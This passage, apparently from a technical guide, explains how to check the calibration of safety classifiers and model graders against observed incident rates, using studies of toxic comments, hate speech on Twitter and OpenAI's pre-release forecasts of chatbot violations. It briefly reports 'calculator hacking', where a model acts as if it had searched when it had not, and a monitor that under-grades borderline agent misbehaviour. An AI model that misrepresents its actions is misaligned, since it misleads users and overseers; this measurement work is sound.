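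The 93.3% from Farag and colleagues concerns only the order of the severity scores, though it looks better than the other severity results. The two language models' scores also had a rank correlation of 0.94. Halving every score would leave both figures unchanged, so they support using the grades to check discrimination but not calibration.

Agreement between two language models doesn't show that either is right. In Hu's check of the Aegis labels, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.91) but less with the existing labels (0.68 and 0.61). The labels may be wrong, or both models may be applying a different definition of "unsafe" from the one behind the labels.

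SafeAtlas Guard exactly matched human judgments on 59.8% of items, compared with 52.5% for the kind of labels it was trained on. Some of its apparent errors on the benchmark may therefore be errors in the labels.

#### Grades that mix severity with likelihood

Model graders sometimes measure a different quantity from the one a classifier predicts. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade the harmfulness of chatbot responses as negligible, low, moderate or high. A response counts as negligible if the worst harm it could cause is minor, or if harm is extremely unlikely. A response that would probably cause slight harm can therefore get the same grade as one with a tiny chance of causing a disaster. A classifier that predicted worst-case severity perfectly would look badly calibrated against these grades.

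Yuan and colleagues also asked people to rate responses, but on a different scale, from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe). Both the people and the model graders rated GPT-5 safer than the older o3. This agreement supports the comparison between the two chatbots, but it doesn't show whether the harm grades of individual responses are correct.

#### Copied grades

In *MME-Safety*, Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave 3,801 image-text pairs potential harm scores from 0 to 10. To save money and keep the scores consistent, they had GPT-4o score only two of the nine versions of each kind of request and copied the results to the others. Based on the proportions in the dataset, GPT-4o scored roughly 840 pairs. If it misjudged one, the same error appears in several versions, so standard errors that treat all 3,801 scores as independent would be too small.

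### A grader that avoids extreme levels

Suppose a grader is reluctant to use the ends of a scale from 0 to 4 and halves every message's distance from the middle. It grades level 0 as 1 and level 4 as 3. It grades half of the messages at level 1 as 1 and the other half as 2, and treats level 3 in the same way, dividing it between 2 and 3. On average:

grade = 1 + 0.5 × true level

If a classifier's expected severities are perfectly calibrated to the true levels, the average grade at each prediction μ̂ is 1 + 0.5 · μ̂. The slope is therefore 0.5, and the predictions appear twice as spread out as they should be. If the average true level is 0.4, the average grade is 1.2, so α_c is +0.8 and the classifier also appears to underestimate severity.

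A classifier trained to match this grader would have the opposite problem. It would have a slope of 1 and an α_c of 0 when checked against the same grader, but a slope of 2 when checked against the true levels. A developer who uses one language model to label both the training and validation data could therefore report perfect calibration for a classifier that badly underestimates the most severe messages.

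The threshold checks would expose this grader because it never uses level 0 or level 4. The outcome therefore doesn't vary at the first and last thresholds, so the logistic regression has no finite slope there.

A grader's occasional mistakes can also distort the check when severe messages are rare. Suppose a grader recognises 80% of level 4 messages and wrongly puts 1% of all others at level 4. If 1% of messages are truly at level 4, the grader will put 1.8% there. It will put about 1.1% of messages with a predicted probability of 0.001 at level 4, and about 40.5% of those with a predicted probability of 0.5. The calibration slope between these two groups is 0.60, even though the predicted probabilities are correct.

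Having people regrade a random sample can correct both the average and the slope. Suppose the model's grades average 1.2 over 5,000 messages, and human grades on a random 400 of them average 0.8 lower than the model's grades on the same messages. The corrected average is 0.4. For the slope, the analyst regresses the model's grades on expected severity in the full set, then regresses the difference between human and model grades on expected severity in the regraded sample, and adds the two slopes. With the grader that halves distances, both slopes are 0.5, so their sum is the correct value of 1. The confidence interval has to include the uncertainty from the 400 human grades, which will often be the larger part.

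## Predicted and observed incident rates on live platforms

A platform that scores every comment can predict its total number of violations by adding up the scores. If a classifier gives a million comments an average violation probability of 0.08, the expected total is 80,000:

expected violations = Σ p̂

Dividing the predicted total by the number of comments gives the predicted prevalence, which is the predicted share of comments that break the rules. The total is right only if α_c is 0 on those comments, so anyone who publishes such an estimate is making that claim about calibration-in-the-large.

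Calibration is harder to check on a live platform than on a benchmark because most traffic is unlabeled. The observed incident total is usually an estimate too, and several common ways of estimating it make a perfect classifier look badly calibrated.

### Toxic comments on three platforms

Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, estimated what share of comments on news stories were toxic on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube each week in 2022. They used the Perspective API, a Google Jigsaw service that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. For each story, they took the same number of comments from each platform so that a controversial story with many comments on one platform would not distort the comparison.

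To calibrate the scores, Wu and Resnick chose about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021. Five crowd workers judged whether each comment was toxic, and their majority vote set the label. Wu and Resnick then fitted a logistic regression of the labels on the scores for each platform. This resembles the recalibration regression, but it uses the raw score instead of its logit, so its coefficient is not a calibration slope.

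All the calibration curves lay below the diagonal, so fewer than half of the comments with a score of 0.5 were toxic, and adding up the raw scores greatly overestimated the number of toxic comments on every platform. After calibration, an estimated 12.93% of comments on YouTube, 9.39% on Twitter/X and 7.75% on Reddit were toxic in 2022. The Reddit sample left out comments that moderators had removed, so part of Reddit's lower figure may be due to moderation rather than more polite users.

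Nobody labelled the comments from 2022, so these percentages are predictions with no observed rates to compare them with. They depend on some relationship between scores and labels staying the same after August 2021.

#### Two ways to carry a calibration forward

One option is to assume that the calibration curve is stable, meaning that comments with a given score are as likely to be toxic as before. The intercept and slope of the recalibration regression then stay the same.

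The alternative is to assume that toxic and harmless comments each keep the same distribution of scores, but that the proportion of toxic comments may have changed. The slope then stays the same and the free intercept changes with the proportion.

The two assumptions can give very different answers. Suppose that 20% of comments in the labelled month had a high score and 80% a low one, and that 60% of the high-scoring comments and 10% of the low-scoring ones were toxic. So 20% of all comments were toxic. By coincidence, 60% of toxic comments and 10% of harmless ones had a high score.

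| High-scoring comments in a later week | Toxic, assuming a stable curve | Toxic, assuming stable score distributions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 0% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 25% | 40% |

In the last row, assuming a stable curve gives 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%. Assuming stable score distributions, the toxic share π satisfies 0.6π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.3, so π is 40%. The stable-curve estimate always stays between 10% and 60%, while the stable-distribution estimate amplifies every change in the scores and can reach 0% or 100%.

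Wu and Resnick simulated both situations with a strong classifier, which separated the two classes well, and a weak one.

| What stayed the same | Classifier | True rate, old data | True rate, new data | Estimate, stable curve | Estimate, stable score distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score distributions | Strong | 20.0% | 60.0% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| Score distributions | Weak | 20.0% | 60.0% | 23.9% | 60.5% |
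| Calibration curve | Strong | 23.1% | 59.7% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 31.2% | 33.4% | 33.3% | 98.0% |

Even the weak classifier gave a good estimate when the assumption was right, but a wrong assumption produced errors of 3 to 7 percentage points for the strong classifier and 36 to 65 for the weak one. Discrimination therefore matters for predicting totals because it limits the error from a wrong assumption.

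In the real data, the choice of assumption affected the estimates much more than sampling error did. Towards the end of 2022, Twitter/X was estimated to be more toxic than Reddit if the calibration curve was assumed stable, but less toxic if the score distributions were assumed stable. A confidence interval that reflects only the number of labelled comments would omit this uncertainty.

An unplanned change to the API provided some evidence about which assumption was better. In May 2022, Wu and Resnick noticed that the API had begun returning much lower scores for many comments. They fitted new curves for the new version using the comments from August 2021. The stable-curve estimates then changed little across the API change, while the other method's dropped sharply. Toxicity probably didn't fall on all three platforms that week, so this result favours the stable curve. It doesn't show that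 the estimated level was right, because the curves for both API versions relied on the same old labels.

A stable calibration curve is a much worse assumption when the comments come from a different community. Rajadesingan, Budak and Resnick (2021), in *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)*, scored Reddit comments for political content and had people label a sample. Among comments with scores between 0.5 and 0.6, 47.5% of those from forums devoted to politics were political, compared with 18.9% of those from other forums. Their figures imply that about 8.6% of all comments in the other forums were political. Applying the curve from the political forums would have given an estimate of 26%, about three times as high.

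Perspective's last day of service is December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not provide direct help with migration (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). After that, Wu and Resnick's curves will be useful only for comments that already have Perspective scores. Anyone who switches to another classifier will need to fit a new curve, as Wu and Resnick did in May 2022. It helps to rescore a fixed set of labelled comments every week, because any change in their scores must come from the classifier.

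### Hate speech in representative samples of tweets

Counting violations in a random sample avoids these assumptions. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 30,000 tweets in each of eight languages from all public tweets posted during 24 hours in September 2022. Three native speakers judged each tweet against Twitter's policy on hateful conduct. On average, 0.29% of tweets were hateful.

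To express this as exposure, they multiplied the rate by the number of tweets a person reads in a day:

expected hateful tweets per day = prevalence × 200

The average of 0.59 hateful tweets a day is roughly one every two days. The rate ranges from 0.21 for someone who reads only Portuguese to 1.21 for someone who reads only French. The calculation assumes that a user sees 200 tweets a day, based on 34 minutes of use at about six tweets a minute. It also assumes a chronological feed, and exposure could be higher in a feed that promotes posts with many reactions.

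Even 30,000 labels give a fairly imprecise rate when violations are this rare. The English sample contained 58 hateful tweets, which is compatible with a true average of 44 to 75 in samples of this size, or 0.29 to 0.50 per 200 tweets. Only one of the 58 was violent, so the sample is of little use for checking predictions about the most severe category.

Tonneau and colleagues compared classifiers by average precision, which depends only on ranking. Their best classifiers placed about half of all hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores. The team also released the labels and model scores for their sampled tweets, so anyone could add up a classifier's scores in each language, compare the total with the number of hateful tweets, and fit the recalibration regression.

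### A published forecast and its outcome

OpenAI has published predicted and observed rates at which a chatbot's replies break the rules. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with GPT-5.2, removed the last reply and had the newer GPT-5.4 write another. A language model graded the new replies, and the share it marked as violations was the predicted rate. After GPT-5.4's release, the same grader assessed replies from about 700,000 real conversations to give the observed rate.

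The researchers registered forecasts before the release in March 2026. They revised the forecasts in April, after improving the simulation but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The table gives violations per 100,000 replies for some of the 20 categories. The O/E ratios and both sets of totals are calculated from the published rates.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | O/E |
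|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.20 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.74 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.55 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.00 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.03 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 0.67 |
| All 11 categories of disallowed content | 241.6 | 221.5 | 311.5 | 1.41 |
| All 9 categories of misaligned behaviour | 964.0 | 1,000.1 | 1,132.8 | 1.13 |

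For disallowed content, α_c with a log link is +0.34, so the forecasts were clearly too low overall. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given a better total, with an O/E of 1.29. A Poisson recalibration regression across the 11 categories gives a slope of 0.90. The 95% interval is roughly 0.65 to 1.15 after allowing for the large differences between categories, so the slope is not clear evidence that the forecasts were too spread out.

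Williams and colleagues likewise found no evidence in their registered comparison across all 20 categories that the simulation predicted better than the previous model's rates. However, the simulation came closer to the observed rates in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000, and the observed rate was 35.2 per 100,000. To find the cause of the errors, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product rather than from changes in what users asked.

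OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast across this and earlier releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, which leaves out the rarest and possibly most serious incidents.

Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides the grader's errors. If the grader missed 60% of violations both times, the forecast and the observed rate would both be 60% too low, and O/E would be unchanged. The comparison tests whether OpenAI can predict how many violations its grader will find.

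Later forecasts have been harder to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) predicted that 56 in 100,000 replies would count as harassment. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) explains that the simulation had changed too much for the GPT-5.5 forecasts to be compared fairly with production data. It predicts 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But when OpenAI simulated both models with the new method, it found no significant difference in harassment, so most of the drop from 56 to 8.6 probably comes from the change in measurement. A developer who wants to check a forecast has to keep using the old measuring procedure until the outcomes are known.

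### Incidents that nobody records

Many platforms will count only the incidents they detect. If they detect a fraction d of them, the recorded average is d times the true average. With a log link, this adds ln d to α_c:

recorded average = d × true average

recorded α_c = true α_c + ln d

With d = 0.4, a perfect model has an α_c of −0.92 and an O/E ratio of 0.4, so its predictions look 2.5 times too high. Recalibrating the model to the observed counts would make it underestimate the true number of incidents by 60%.

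On Twitter, 20% of hateful tweets had been removed five months after posting, compared with 56% of scams and 50% of adult content. With removals as the reference label, a perfect classifier would have appeared to overpredict hate by a factor of 4.9, scams by 1.8 and adult content by 2.0.

Even the 20% overstates enforcement, because it includes tweets that users deleted themselves. Account suspensions, which only Twitter can impose, removed just 8.6% of hateful tweets. After adjusting for other tweet characteristics, Tonneau and colleagues found that hateful tweets were only about 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than other tweets, so hate was probably not the reason for many of the removals.

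A constant d changes the slope for probabilities but not for counts. With d = 0.4, violation rates of 0.5 and 0.9 are recorded as 0.20 and 0.36. The predicted log-odds differ by 2.20 and the recorded log-odds by 0.81, so the slope between these two points is 0.37. The effect is small when violations are rare, because odds and probabilities are then nearly equal.

#### Detection that rises with predicted risk

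Platforms often look harder at accounts with high predictions. Suppose the detected fraction is 0.4 × μ̂^0.2 and the model is perfect.

| Predicted and true incidents per account | Share detected | Recorded incidents per account |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 0.025 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.40 |
| 10 | 63% | 6.3 |

If the predictions μ̂ are exactly right and the platform detects a fraction 0.4 × μ̂^0.2 of incidents, the recorded average is 0.4 × μ̂^0.2 × μ̂ = 0.4 × μ̂^1.2. The calibration slope is then 1.2 instead of 1, so the predictions look too close together even though they are correct. The exponent in the detection rate adds to the model's true slope, so a model with a true slope of 0.8 would appear to have a slope of 1. The formula can only hold over a limited range, since a platform can't detect more than 100% of incidents.

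Detection can also depend on how severe an incident is. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents with a classifier that grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4. According to the GPT-5.5 system card, the classifier graded 97.6% of clear level 3 cases at level 3 or above, but only 69% of borderline ones. It graded 98.2% of the borderline cases at level 2 or above, so most of those it graded too low were only one level off. Counts based on this monitor would therefore be nearly complete for incidents at level 2 or above, but too low for incidents at level 3 or above.

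Tonneau and colleagues, however, found that Twitter removed violent hate about as often as other hate (20.0% and 20.4% of tweets, respectively), though only 60 of the tweets were violent. A platform therefore can't assume that its records are more complete for severe incidents. It has to estimate d separately for each range of predictions and severity, by having reviewers search random samples for incidents that the usual process missed.

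### Labels for flagged posts only

Reviewers mostly see posts that a classifier has flagged. If they reviewed only the top 3.2% of tweets by score, they would find about half of the hateful tweets but learn nothing about the classifier's accuracy below that cutoff.

Here is an invented example with 10,000 posts:

| Predicted probability | Posts | Expected violations | Actual violations | Posts reviewed | Violations found |
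|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9,000 | 90 | 180 | 450 | 9 |
| 0.30 | 1,000 | 300 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 |
| All | 10,000 | 390 | 480 | 1,450 | 309 |

If the platform reviews only the 1,000 flagged posts, O/E is exactly 1 and the classifier looks perfect. Adding a random 5% of the other posts barely changes this when every reviewed post counts equally, because the reviewed posts have 304.5 expected violations and 309 observed ones. The correction is to weight each post by one divided by its probability of being reviewed:

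O/E = Σ w·y / Σ w·p̂, with w = 1 / P(reviewed)

Flagged posts get a weight of 1 and unflagged posts a weight of 20. The weighted totals are 480 observed and 390 expected incidents, so the correct O/E is 1.23.

The weights make the estimate less precise, because each of the nine violations found among low-scoring posts represents 20. A count of nine is compatible with a true average of 4.1 to 17.1, so O/E could range from about 0.98 to 1.65 from this uncertainty alone. Reviewing more low-scoring posts would narrow that range much faster than reviewing more flagged ones. Weighting cannot correct the estimate if the platform never reviews low-scoring posts, because their probability of review is zero.

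The slope is less sensitive to this kind of selection. As Wu and Resnick point out, choosing posts by score doesn't change the violation rate at each score, and in this example the slope is 0.81 with or without weights. With many different scores, the weighted and unweighted slopes can differ if the calibration curve isn't a straight line on the logit scale.

User reports are harder to correct for. People tend to report posts that look like violations, so reported posts with a score of 0.01 break the rules far more often than unreported posts with the same score. Weighting by score can't correct this, so the platform also needs a random sample of unreported posts.

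### Several incidents from one account

A random sample of posts is poorly suited to checking predictions about accounts. Tonneau and colleagues' 706 hateful tweets came from 702 accounts, but they sampled such a small fraction of the day's tweets that they would rarely pick two from the same account, even if many accounts posted hate repeatedly. An account with 25 violations is also 25 times as likely to enter a sample of violations as an account with one. To check predicted counts, the platform has to sample accounts and review everything each one posted during the period.

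Repeated incidents can also cause detection to rise with predicted risk. For example, a platform might have 100 accounts with one incident each and four accounts with 25 each, all correctly predicted. It has a 40% chance of noticing any given incident, and it searches the whole account whenever it notices one. It will find about 40 of the 100 single incidents. On each of the other four accounts, it will almost certainly notice at least one incident and therefore find all 25.

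The platform records 140 of the 200 incidents, so the O/E is 0.70. The recorded averages are 0.4 and 25, a ratio of 62.5. The model predicted a ratio of 25, so the slope is 1.28. An ordinary and sensible investigation policy causes this distortion. If the platform recorded how it found each incident, the analyst could estimate the slope from the 40% that it noticed independently.

### Users who adapt and traffic that changes

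People who want to break the rules learn which words a classifier catches. Suppose a classifier gives 100 posts a probability of 0.8 and 900 posts a probability of 0.1. The first group contains 80 violations and the second contains 90, so the classifier is right on average for both. Half of the 80 users responsible for the high-scoring violations then reword their posts, which lowers the scores of those posts to 0.1.

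The number of violations is still 170, but the expected total falls from 170 to 142, so O/E rises to 1.20. The slope falls to 0.70 because only 67% of the posts scored 0.8 are now violations, while the rate among those scored 0.1 has risen to 14%. Checks over time would distinguish this pattern from overfitting by showing that the model was calibrated until users changed their behaviour.

Traffic also changes without anyone trying to evade detection. In OpenAI's data, a typical category's violation rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt, OpenAI's standing instructions to the model, may account for some of this variation. A two-week validation period could therefore give an O/E ratio that no longer holds a month later, however many conversations it covers.

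### Actions that prevent the predicted outcome

A platform can still check a message classifier after blocking messages, provided it keeps them so that a reviewer can decide whether they break the rules. Leaving blocked messages out of the observed total makes the check inaccurate. Similarly, the forecasts in the GPT-5.5 card describe the model's replies before other safeguards act, and OpenAI expected the rate in actual use to be lower. Comparing those forecasts with what users finally saw would make even perfect forecasts look too high.

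Predictions about accounts are harder to check, because the platform may prevent the predicted incidents. Suppose a model correctly predicts that, if the platform does nothing, 900 accounts will average 0.1 incidents each and another 100 will average 4. The platform restricts the 100 high-risk accounts, which prevents three-quarters of their incidents, so it records 190 incidents instead of 490. O/E is 0.39 and the slope is 0.62, so the predictions appear too high and too spread out, and they would appear even more so if the restrictions were more effective.

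The cleanest solution is to leave a random 10% of the high-risk accounts unrestricted and give each of them a weight of 10. These ten accounts should cause about 40 incidents, which count as 400 after weighting, so the expected slope is 1 again. With only 40 incidents, the estimated rate is accurate to within about a third. For spam, a platform might accept 30 extra incidents to learn whether its model works.

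A platform could not reasonably withhold action on credible threats or child abuse to see how many incidents follow. It might instead record the model's predictions for a trial period before anyone acts on them, but existing safeguards would still prevent some incidents. Otherwise, it can check calibration only for accounts below the threshold for action. Applying the slope from those accounts to accounts above the threshold assumes that the same power law holds for the accounts that matter most, and the platform has no outcomes to test that assumption.
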